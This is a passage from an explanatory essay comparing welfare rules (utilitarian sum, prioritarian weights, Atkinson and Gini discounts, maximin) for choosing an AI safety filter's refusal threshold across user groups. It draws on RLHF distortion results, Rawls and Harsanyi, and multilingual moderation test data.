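in the worst case, with each user's utility for a reply between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best average, and 2 means that it may get only half. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own utilities, multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the reply they like better.

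Some loss is unavoidable because a choice shows intensity only faintly. Suppose β = 5, and 10% of annotators gain a full point from a detailed biology answer, while the other 90% like a refusal better by 0.044. The two replies then win equally often, although the detailed answer is better by 0.06 on average. Gölz and colleagues build a similar case with many replies and prove that, when each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

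$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} .$$

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is 40% of the optimum. If the company doesn't limit how far training can move the model, the figure for RLHF is proven to be at most the square of that number, about 6.4. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves the 2.5.

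In practice companies also keep the trained model close to the original one, and Gölz and colleagues found that under this constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, the original model almost never writes the most popular reply, but most of the comparisons involve it. Of the other two replies, one is slightly useful to nearly everyone and the other is very useful to a tiny minority. The minority's reply does a little better against the popular one, so it gets the higher score of the two. The company can't move the model far enough to produce the popular reply, so the trained model gives the minority's reply, even though its average utility is far lower.

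The example depends on annotators judging a very different mix of replies from the one the model writes, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Gölz's co-author Nika Haghtalab, answered that question in the 2026 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards and show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as βB, where B bounds the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

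This is good news for RLHF, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on replies that their own model writes. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the model in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model, but a guarantee proportional to β allows a large loss when β is large. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much average utility a commercial chatbot actually loses.

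Better data could shrink the loss. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, recording how long people take to choose reduces the distortion to 1 as the data grow, because response time carries information about how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise the sum or any other social welfare function.

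### A good average with badly served users

Low distortion protects only the average across all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole and doesn't extend to subgroups. Biologists could therefore do very badly even under a method with the best possible distortion, as they do under A.

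*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained by RLHF affects each person, on average, exactly as if it drew an annotator at random for each question and followed that person's choice. The result assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. It is consistent with the Borda result because a system that always picks the top-scoring reply picks the Borda winner, while one that keeps the learned probabilities behaves like the random draw. If the operator chose a setting by drawing a random user, it would run A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time, and biologists would average 0.23.

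One advantage of the random draw is that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, whereas annotators can sometimes manipulate a Borda count. But it still has the Pell Grant problem, since a majority with a mild preference will usually override a minority with a strong one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot replies. Under both RLHF and the true utilitarian optimum, some annotators ended up worse off than if the system had picked replies at random. A training method that did maximise total utility could therefore still leave some people badly off.

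The researchers then maximised the sum while keeping every annotator's welfare at or above a floor. Mathematically this is still a weighted sum, with extra weight for exactly those people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the invented example, a floor of 0.50 for every group rules out A and makes B the winner, the same result as giving biologists' answers a weight of 5. In the data, average welfare fell as the floor rose, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of the decline.

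A floor can protect only people whose preferences the developer has recorded. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that in ordinary RLHF, the developer already sets the weights through its choice of annotators. If it hires no biologists, biologists' preferences get no weight, no matter how large a share of the users they are.

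## Should badly served groups count for more, or should inequality lower the score?

The prioritarian rule gives gains gradually less weight as a group's level rises, rather than setting a floor. A gain counts most at 0.20, less at 0.60 and least at 0.90. Even a mild version of the rule changes the best setting in the invented example from A to B.

### How the weights work

The usual formula is

$$W=\sum_g p_g\,\frac{h_g^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

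where $p_g$ is group g's share of users, $h_g$ is its helpfulness and ε is the operator's inequality aversion. At ε = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At ε = 1 the fraction is undefined and ln $h_g$ takes its place. Dividing by 1 − ε keeps the score rising with helpfulness when ε is above 1 and the power is negative.

The weight on a small gain is the slope of this function, which is $h^{-\varepsilon}$. A gain at level x therefore counts $(y/x)^{\varepsilon}$ times as much as the same gain at level y. Under A, biologists are at 0.20 and general users at 0.96, so an extra answer for a biologist counts 4.8 times as much as one for a general user if ε is 1, and 23 times as much if ε is 2.

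The values of W are hard to read (at ε = 2 they are all negative). The British economist Anthony Atkinson, who put this family of rules into wide use in 1970, converted them back to the original scale:

$$h^{*}=\Big(\sum_g p_g\,h_g^{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the equally distributed equivalent, the level of helpfulness that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. At ε = 2, A's equivalent is 0.800 and its average is 0.913, so an operator with that ε would accept a loss of up to 0.113 in average helpfulness to have everyone served equally well.

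| Setting | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.913** | **0.900** | 0.879 | 0.800 | 0.419 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.895 | 0.893 | **0.891** | **0.887** | **0.866** | 0.803 |
| C | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.828 | **0.825** |
| D | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

B overtakes A when ε reaches about 0.7, and C overtakes B when ε reaches a value between 8 and 9. As ε grows without limit, the score approaches the level of the worst-served group (see "Should the worst-served group decide?").

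The crossover at ε = 0.7 agrees with the earlier finding that B has the larger utilitarian sum once an answer is worth more than 1.9 times as much to a biologist as to anyone else. At this ε, the first extra answer for a biologist counts three times as much as one for a general user. That weight falls as the biologists' level rises, and it averages about 1.9 over the move from 0.20 to 0.60.

Group size still matters a great deal. If biologists were 0.5% of users instead of 5%, B would score higher than A only if ε were above about 2.9. A prioritarian operator with a moderate ε can therefore leave a very small group at 0.20, just as a utilitarian would.

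### Choosing ε

One way to find a value for ε is to ask people. The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage would be acceptable. An operator can ask the same question about answers. Someone who would take ten answers from users at 0.96 to provide one more at 0.20, but would not take eleven, has an ε of about ln 10/ln 4.8, or 1.5. The operator could also ask about the actual choice between A and B. Per 1,000 requests, moving from A to B takes 38 answers from well-served users and gives 20 to badly served ones, and anyone who approves only because they give priority to badly served users has an ε above 0.7. Responses may depend on the wording and on whether respondents expect to be among the losers.

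Another way is to infer ε from taxes. Suppose a government sets income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of well-being. If a is a taxpayer's average tax rate and m the rate on the last pound earned, then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

An average rate of 20% and a marginal rate of 30% give 1.6. But tax codes also reflect lobbying, administrative convenience and worries about people working less, so the number may be a poor measure of anyone's considered view of fairness.

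Governments that weigh costs and benefits by income have had to settle on a figure. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which guides spending decisions across the UK government, gives the weight for an income group as

$$\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3},$$

after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound for a group on half the median income counts as about £2.46. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted result alongside, a practice an AI company could easily copy.

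HM Treasury uses a different value for the same quantity, 1.0, in *Discounting* (2026), which covers the comparison of present and future benefits and cites published estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* re-examines the 1.0 value.

In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, issued a new version of its guidance, Circular A-4, with weights that agencies could use. It withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine experts who reviewed the changes before they took effect thought the approach to distribution was ill-advised.

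Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, takes the other side. He worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and thinks agencies can do such analyses quickly. He cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for ε. When ε is 1.6, a dollar counts about 2.5 times as much at the 25th percentile of household income as at the median, and about half as much at the 75th.

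In the invented example, every value from 1.0 to 2.0 leads to B, so an operator would reach the same decision with any of these official figures. Whether the operator should use them is much less clear, because they measure how quickly an extra pound or dollar loses its value to a person as that person gets richer. Economists estimate this from choices about insurance and saving, and a strict utilitarian can accept the resulting weights because they only convert money into well-being. Prioritarian weights go further by giving a gain in well-being more moral importance when the person who receives it is badly off.

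A figure for money also doesn't automatically apply to other goods. The Treasury drops this part of the calculation for health, reasoning that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people grow richer. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* similarly objects that applying the American weights to the risk of death could distribute protection inequitably. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for answers from an AI system. The first useful answer of the day may be worth far more than the hundredth, or a biologist may need all the steps of an analysis before any of them is useful.

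If both effects are present, they compound. Suppose a user's well-being from the system rises with the square root of h, and the operator then applies priority weights to that well-being with an ε of 0.5. The result is the fourth root of h, which is equivalent to applying an ε of 0.75 directly to h. A still ranks first under either step alone, but B ranks first when both apply.

Acland also limits his weights to between 0.2 and 5, because without a cap the very poorest could dominate the calculation, an effect he calls "the tyranny of the poor". He admits that these limits are arbitrary and says the important thing is that analysts agree on them. In the invented example, a cap of 5 relative to general users would rule out C at any ε, since C beats B only if a biologist's gain counts about 9.7 times as much as a loss to the others. Adopting a cap may therefore matter more than the choice of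 ε.

### Lowering the average for inequality

A different approach starts from the average and reduces it according to how unequal the levels are:

$$\text{score}=\bar h\,(1-I),$$

where $\bar h$ is the population-weighted average and I is an inequality index that is 0 when everyone is at the same level. Most such indices obey the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It holds that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one reduces inequality if nothing is lost on the way and the two don't end up further apart than they began. If an operator could take ten answers from general users and give ten to biologists under A, the principle would favour it. The prioritarian rule agrees whenever ε is above 0, while the utilitarian sum is indifferent. The principle can't settle the choice between A and B, because that move takes 38 answers to deliver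 20.

Atkinson's index is $1-h^{*}/\bar h$, the share of the average that the operator would give up for perfect equality. Multiplying the average by one minus this index gives $h^{*}$, so the discounted average ranks the settings exactly as the prioritarian rule does.

The better-known Gini index is half the average gap between two randomly chosen users, divided by the average level. The table compares the two discounts, with ε = 1 for the Atkinson index:

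| Setting | Average | Atkinson index (ε = 1) | Average after Atkinson discount | Gini index | Average after Gini discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.913** | 0.037 | 0.879 | 0.047 | 0.870 |
| B | 0.895 | 0.004 | **0.891** | 0.025 | **0.873** |
| C | 0.830 | 0.0004 | 0.829 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| D | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |

At ε = 1 the two discounts put the settings in the same order. At ε = 2 the Atkinson discount drops A below C, but the Gini discount keeps A second because it weights people by rank instead of level. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, define the general form, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and adds up their levels with weights that never increase from one person to the next. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin.

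With the ordinary Gini index, someone ahead of a share q of the population has a weight of 2(1 − q). Biologists, the bottom 5%, have an average weight of 1.95, second-language users 1.75 and general users 0.80. A biologist's gain counts 2.4 times as much as a general user's, which is just enough for B to beat A. Biologists would have the same weight if they were at 0.85 under A, as long as they were still last. This is a weakness for anyone who thinks severe deprivation deserves more concern than being slightly behind.

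Rank weights have an advantage when the data are poor. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that with Gini weights averaging one, the score can't be off by more than the largest error in any person's level. With power-mean rules like Atkinson's, the bound grows with the ratio of the highest level to the lowest. If the biologists' actual level under A were 0.25 instead of 0.20, A's equivalent at ε = 2 would rise from 0.800 to 0.833, although only one user in twenty is a biologist. The worst-served group is often small, so its level may also be the hardest to estimate.

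The United Nations Development Programme already uses a discount of this kind in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which reduces each country's scores for health, education and income by an Atkinson index with ε = 1. Its statisticians add a year to everyone's schooling before calculating inequality, because the formula can't handle people with none. An operator whose data include users who received no useful answers would need a similar fix, and the choice of fix can affect the ranking (see "Can one group's helpfulness be compared with another's?").

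The professional network LinkedIn provides a precedent closer to an AI product. In 2020 its researchers described using the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, in A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The index can help show when a change raises average use mainly by helping people who were already very active. An AI company could test a new classifier this way, with useful answers per user as the outcome. It would also need to check the average, because measured inequality also falls when the best-served users get fewer useful answers and nobody else gets more.

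### Equality or priority?

The prioritarian rule and the Atkinson discount always pick the same setting, but for different reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the distinction in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* Egalitarians think it is bad for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, regardless of how they compare with other people. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

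If every user of a system were a biologist with a score of 0.20, an egalitarian would find no inequality to object to, but a prioritarian would give the biologists' gains the same high weight as before.

Parfit also set out the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains. Blinding the sighted would be good in one way, because it would remove the inequality between them and the blind. Many people find this absurd because they think nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

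In the invented example, an operator that cared only about minimising inequality would choose setting D over C, even though every group does better under C.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so D can be better than C in one respect and much worse overall. The discounted averages are consistent with this view. Raising anyone's level raises the score, so neither the Atkinson nor the Gini version ever ranks D above C. A cruder formula can. For example, if the score is the average minus λ times the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, D scores higher than C whenever λ is above about 1.44. An operator that writes its own formula should check that a gain for one group, with no loss to any other, never lowers the score.

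Larry Temkin, another philosopher, rejects the objection's premise. He thinks an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, as when wicked people fare better than good ones. Equality may also matter for its effects. Users who learn that a system serves people like them worse may feel that the company sees them as second-class customers. That is a reason to value small gaps, but the effect would have to be very strong to justify D, because C already has a gap of only 0.09.

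### Fairness software that levels down

Levelling down is a practical risk whenever a team aims to narrow a gap between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many standard methods for making classifiers fair level down by default.

They illustrate the mechanism with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers first reclassify some uncertain Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. The designers can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying uncertain white patients from high risk to low, but then more of those patients' cancers go undetected and no Black patient benefits.

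Software takes this second step because it is programmed to equalise a rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the classifier's least confident predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Changing a few in each group therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than changing many in the disadvantaged group alone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used toolkits. They used Fairlearn to enforce three kinds of parity between men and women on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, and they used IBM's AI Fairness 360 on a credit dataset. In each case the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. They also cite a 2022 computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

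The computer-vision result is a clear case of levelling down. The toolkit results are more ambiguous because one group gained while the other lost, and a prioritarian might approve of that trade. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the drop alone doesn't establish levelling down, since the loss must also have done nothing to produce the gain. They also note that standard reports give only the gap, so a reader can't tell who gained or lost.

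The same could happen with refusals. The HaloGuard filter wrongly flagged 61% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 16% in English. A team told to equalise the two rates could do so by flagging more English prompts, without helping Hindi speakers. This differs from the cancer example because a stricter English filter would also stop some harmful requests. To tell whether a change levels down, the team would have to compare settings with the same expected harm, as the invented example does.

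Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of parity between groups. Designers set a level of performance that every group must get, then improve performance for any group below it without lowering it for the others. Gaps between groups are still a useful sign that something may be wrong. But choosing the minimum is a value judgment, and the minimum doesn't determine how to weigh gains above it.

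### Priority when outcomes are uncertain

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different problem, this one with prioritarianism itself, in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). They imagine a person who will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal odds. She must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would cure the slight impairment, and the other would make the very severe one somewhat less severe. The sizes of the benefits make it rational for her to be indifferent between the two treatments.

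Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing on her behalf should be indifferent as well. But if half of a group will certainly develop the slight impairment and the other half the very severe one, the stranger should favour those who will be worse off, because their loss isn't balanced by any prospect of their own. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse outcome in both cases, which seems to miss the difference between one life and several. This objection is close to the one Rawls and Nozick made against utilitarianism.

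A user of an AI system can be in a similar position. Suppose her next project is equally likely to fall in a restricted field, where the system's helpfulness to her would be 0.20, or an unrestricted one, where it would be 0.80. One change to the system would add 0.20 in the restricted field, and another would add 0.20 in the unrestricted field. If helpfulness measures what is good for her, the two changes offer her equally good prospects. But with ε = 1 and weights applied to final levels, the operator values the first change about three times as highly as the second.

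Parfit later accepted this consequence. On his view, a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who would otherwise be badly off, even when the only alternative is to benefit the same person in better circumstances. The drawback is that the operator may sometimes choose what is worse for that person by her own reckoning. Another reply is to apply the weights to each person's expected level. The operator is then indifferent in the one-person case and still favours the badly served when the users are different people. But this version violates the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem, as the earlier coin-toss example showed.

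Researchers who build these rules into AI systems differ on whether to weight expected levels or the levels people actually end up with. Pardeshi and colleagues weight expected levels, partly because someone who happens to receive nothing in one round would otherwise dominate the score or make it meaningless. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, weight actual levels. For refusals, expected levels seem more suitable, because a user who makes five requests may have an unusually good or bad record by chance.

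### Two uses in AI research

Park and colleagues study when an assistant should ask users about their preferences instead of guessing. Their model has two types of user with mostly opposite tastes on n yes-or-no features. The assistant can ask about k features and must guess the rest. A user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so each question and each wrong guess lowers utility by one.

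With a utilitarian sum and a small enough minority, the best policy is to ask nothing and give everyone what the majority wants. As inequality aversion (ε) rises, the assistant starts to hedge with answers that mix the two user types' tastes. The best number of questions also rises at first, but in several of the plotted cases it later falls back to zero. Inequality aversion doesn't simply favour more questions, because asking about everything would make all users equal at a utility of zero.

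A further test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question it asked carried a penalty of 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions was 4 for the utilitarian sum, 9 at ε = 5 and all 10 at ε = 10.

The last result needs a large qualification, because no value of ε can justify asking all ten questions. Asking them leaves every user with a utility of 10 − 3 = 7. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not in the top two" for all ten kinds would make exactly two mistakes per user, leaving everyone at 8. Park and colleagues presumably missed this option because they filled in unasked preferences with the most likely values and varied only the number of questions.

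Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a prioritarian rule to the collection of training data. AI models can predict which of two replies a person would prefer, but they predict some people's choices less accurately than others'. A developer with a limited budget for human labels has to decide whose choices to check. Ding and colleagues measure how well the data represent each person by one minus the average squared error of the labels, then maximise

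$$J=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $U_i$ is that measure and $w_i$ is a weight the developer can raise for a chosen target group. (They write ρ for 1 − ε.) At each step, their method buys the label with the largest estimated gain in J. The expected value of a label is roughly its expected reduction in error, times the person's weight, times $(U_i+0.5)^{-\varepsilon}$.

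The experiments used invented user profiles with synthetic preferences, and a separate test of label selection used opinion survey data. Human labels covered 20% of the comparisons. On the profiles described as African, choosing labels at random gave an average quality of 85.5% overall and 81.8% for the worst-represented tenth. The new method with ε = 0 and equal weights raised these figures to 90.4% and 87.5%.

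Giving priority to the badly represented had little effect. Across the four main sets of profiles, raising ε from 0 to 6 improved the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. This is less surprising given how close the levels were. Before any labels were bought, the average African profile was at 0.82 and the worst tenth at 0.77, so after the shift of 0.5, an ε of 6 gives the worst tenth only about 25% more weight than the average. In setting A, where the levels are far apart, the same ε would give a biologist's gain over 12,000 times the weight of a general user's. An operator therefore needs to know how widely the levels are spread to interpret a value of ε.

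Extra weight for a chosen group had a much larger effect. Doubling the weight of a random tenth of the profiles, with ε = 0, raised quality for that group by 9 to 10 points but lowered it on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Raising ε to 6 returned some of the labels to people outside the group. The group was then still about 4 points better off than under equal weights, but the worst-represented tenth was slightly worse off in three of the four sets.

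Most of these differences disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained models on the resulting data for two of the sets and compared four combinations of weights and ε. Across those combinations, each measure of how well the models predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Using their selection method instead of random choice made a difference of at least 0.37 points. In these experiments, finding the labels that the AI was likely to get wrong mattered more than the choice of welfare function.

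## Should the worst-served group decide?

Maximin, the limit of the prioritarian rule as ε grows, scores each setting by its lowest level alone:

$$W=\min_g h_g .$$

In the invented example, the lowest levels are 0.20 under A, 0.60 under B, 0.75 under C and 0.70 under D, so C wins. Group size doesn't matter, so C would still win if biologists were one user in a million.

Leximin breaks maximin's ties by sorting each setting's levels from lowest to highest and comparing two settings at the first place where their lists differ. Both rules rank C above D, so neither favours levelling down.

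Per 1,000 requests, moving from B to C gives biologists 7.5 more useful answers and the other users 73 fewer. Choosing C over B requires a strong reason to let the worst-off group decide.

### Rawls's argument

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), gave the best-known argument for a rule of this kind. Like Harsanyi, he asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. But people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can't assume they have an equal chance of ending up in each position, because they don't know what their society is like or how likely they are to end up in any position in it. Rawls argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. They would then adopt what he calls the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and power only if these benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

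Rawls didn't recommend maximin for everyday gambles. He thought it reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no trustworthy estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could turn out intolerably.

An operator choosing a safety setting hardly meets these conditions. It knows roughly what share of its users are biologists, and general users care whether they get 0.92 or 0.84. The third condition might hold for someone with no other source of urgent medical information, but a biologist at 0.20 can usually turn to another tool.

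But the case for C doesn't have to rest on attitudes to risk. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls his principle of fairness and the rule for gambles "two very different things". The main argument in his later work is about reciprocity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Under the difference principle, the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off. Moving from C to B would violate that principle, because general users would gain 0.08 and biologists would lose 0.15. An operator that chose C could truthfully tell biologists that no available setting would serve them better as a group.

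Applying the principle to software settings still takes it far beyond its intended use. Rawls meant it for the basic structure of society, the main political and economic institutions that shape people's lives from birth. It concerns primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, so a chatbot's answers are relevant only if they affect one of these. Rawls also excludes positions that people enter voluntarily, and gives dairy farmers and wheat farmers as examples of categories that are too narrow. Under the principle, workers in an industry that suffers from free trade have no complaint if free trade helps the least advantaged overall.

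Biologists seem to be in much the same position as those workers. Hindi speakers have a somewhat better claim, because Rawls accepts race and culture as relevant when they determine people's basic rights, but a false refusal hardly denies anyone basic rights.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that the difference principle gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. He imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, whose life the drug would extend by only a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient. Harsanyi thinks both common sense and utilitarianism favor treating the otherwise healthy patient.

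Safety settings can produce similar cases. Suppose a fifth setting, E, raises helpfulness for biologists from 0.75 to 0.751 and lowers it for everyone else to 0.76. Maximin ranks E above C, although other users lose 1,400 useful answers for each extra one that biologists get.

In response to this kind of objection, Rawls concedes that it seems extraordinary for a billion-dollar gain to the well-off to depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. But he replies that such choices don't arise in practice, because he expects large inequalities to shrink over time in a society with equal liberties, open opportunities and competitive markets. His reply depends on claims about economies, and nothing comparable is true of classifiers. An operator with separate thresholds for many topics can improve answers for one group by worsening them for another in small steps, and the last slight improvement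 for the worst-served group may make answers much worse for other groups.

Rawls also answered Harsanyi's examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to institutions and not to a doctor's treatment of patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept". He points out that a health service faces the doctor's choice on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people, and asks at what number the principles of morality are supposed to change. He is right that numbers alone can't matter. Rawls may have meant the kind of institution, not its size, but then his reply doesn't support an operator that wants to use maximin for a filter.

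Harsanyi accepted maximin as a practical approximation in fields such as income tax, where welfare is hard to compare in detail. An operator could use it for the same reason, since maximin requires comparing how well each group is served but not how much each would gain from a change.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither philosopher made a technical mistake. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. On this view, neither decision theory nor experiments on what people choose behind a veil of ignorance can settle who is right. Those experiments are covered in "How can a setting be chosen when people disagree about the rule?"

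### The choice of groups

Rawls admits "a certain arbitrariness" in identifying the least favoured group. He suggests defining it as either people with about the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income. An operator has many more ways to divide its users, and the division can determine which operating point is chosen.

Suppose the operator finds that virologists, 1% of all users, get much worse service than the other biologists:

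| Setting | Virologists (1%) | Other biologists (4%) | All biologists (5%) | Lowest level, three groups | Lowest level, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.2375 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.20** |
| C | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The averages for biologists and the utilitarian sum are unchanged. Maximin switches from C to B, because B is the best setting for virologists. It would even have selected D if D had served virologists at 0.70 like everyone else. Under the logarithmic rule, each setting's equally distributed equivalent falls by less than 0.01, and B still ranks first.

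The chosen setting keeps changing as users are divided more finely. If 1,000 users send one legitimate request each, each user's helpfulness level is either 0 or 1. All four settings leave somebody at 0, so maximin ranks them equal. Leximin then picks the setting that leaves the fewest people at 0, which is A, with 87. When the only levels are 0 and 1, leximin always picks the same setting as the utilitarian sum. The choice for the same system is therefore C with three groups, B with four, and A with single requests.

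A defender of maximin could argue that virologists were badly served all along and that the coarser table didn't show it. That is a good reason to look for hidden subgroups, but it provides no rule for when to stop looking. Each further division can produce a new worst-off group, and smaller groups are harder to measure.

### Bad luck in the lowest score

Suppose an operator tests twenty groups with 100 requests each, and the system's true success rate is 90% for every group. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}$, or 3 percentage points. On average, the lowest of twenty independent scores falls about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the expected minimum is about

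$$0.90-1.87\times0.03\approx0.84 .$$

A group picked in advance has a 4% chance of scoring 84% or lower, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 56%. An operator that follows maximin might then adjust its filters for a group that scored low by chance, and leave everyone else worse off. The expected lowest score also falls as the number of groups rises, so a company that tests twenty groups will tend to look less fair than one that tests three.

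Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, examine this problem in comparisons between languages. In their simulations, twenty languages have identical error rates of 10%, yet with 100 test cases each, the measured gap between best and worst averages 11.1 points. With 800 cases per language, the gap is still 4.0 points.

A common way to measure such uncertainty is the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and records how much the result varies. It fails for the gap between the best and worst scores because that gap can't be negative. The bootstrap's 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64–76% of the time when it was 10 points.

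Sabadin and colleagues instead shuffle the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language fixed. The average gap after many shuffles is the gap that chance alone would produce. Cases written from the same sentence template have to stay together in each shuffle because they tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers recommend publishing this chance gap next to the observed one, along with the worst-served language's error rate and its margin of error. A test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the rest, and about 800 per language if the difference is 5 points.

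### Five filters in eleven languages

The same study applied this method to five openly available systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. It used one set of harmless messages that resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, and one set of hateful messages without slurs or profanity. The table gives the gap between the best- and worst-served languages in percentage points, with the gap expected by chance in brackets.

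| System | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 (8.5) | 45.7 (19.7) |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 (10.1) | 35.7 (23.3) |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.9 (11.6), without Hindi | 57.1 (22.7) |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 11.2 (11.6) | 68.6 (23.5) |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 (12.6) | 39.3 (12.7) |

For the two larger guard models, the differences between languages in false flags are no greater than chance would produce, so an operator that looked for the language with the most false flags would be reacting to noise. The differences in missed hate are larger than chance would produce for all five systems.

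Counting only false flags can also make a poorly served language look well served. The test writes Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do online, but the keyword list has its Hindi entries in Devanagari script, so it flagged no Hindi messages, harmless or hateful. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged a smaller share of harmless messages in Hindi (19.9%) than in any other language, but it missed 77.1% of the hateful ones. A maximin rule that counted only false refusals would rank Hindi speakers as the best served. A group can also be badly served on both measures. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, more than in any language but Hindi.

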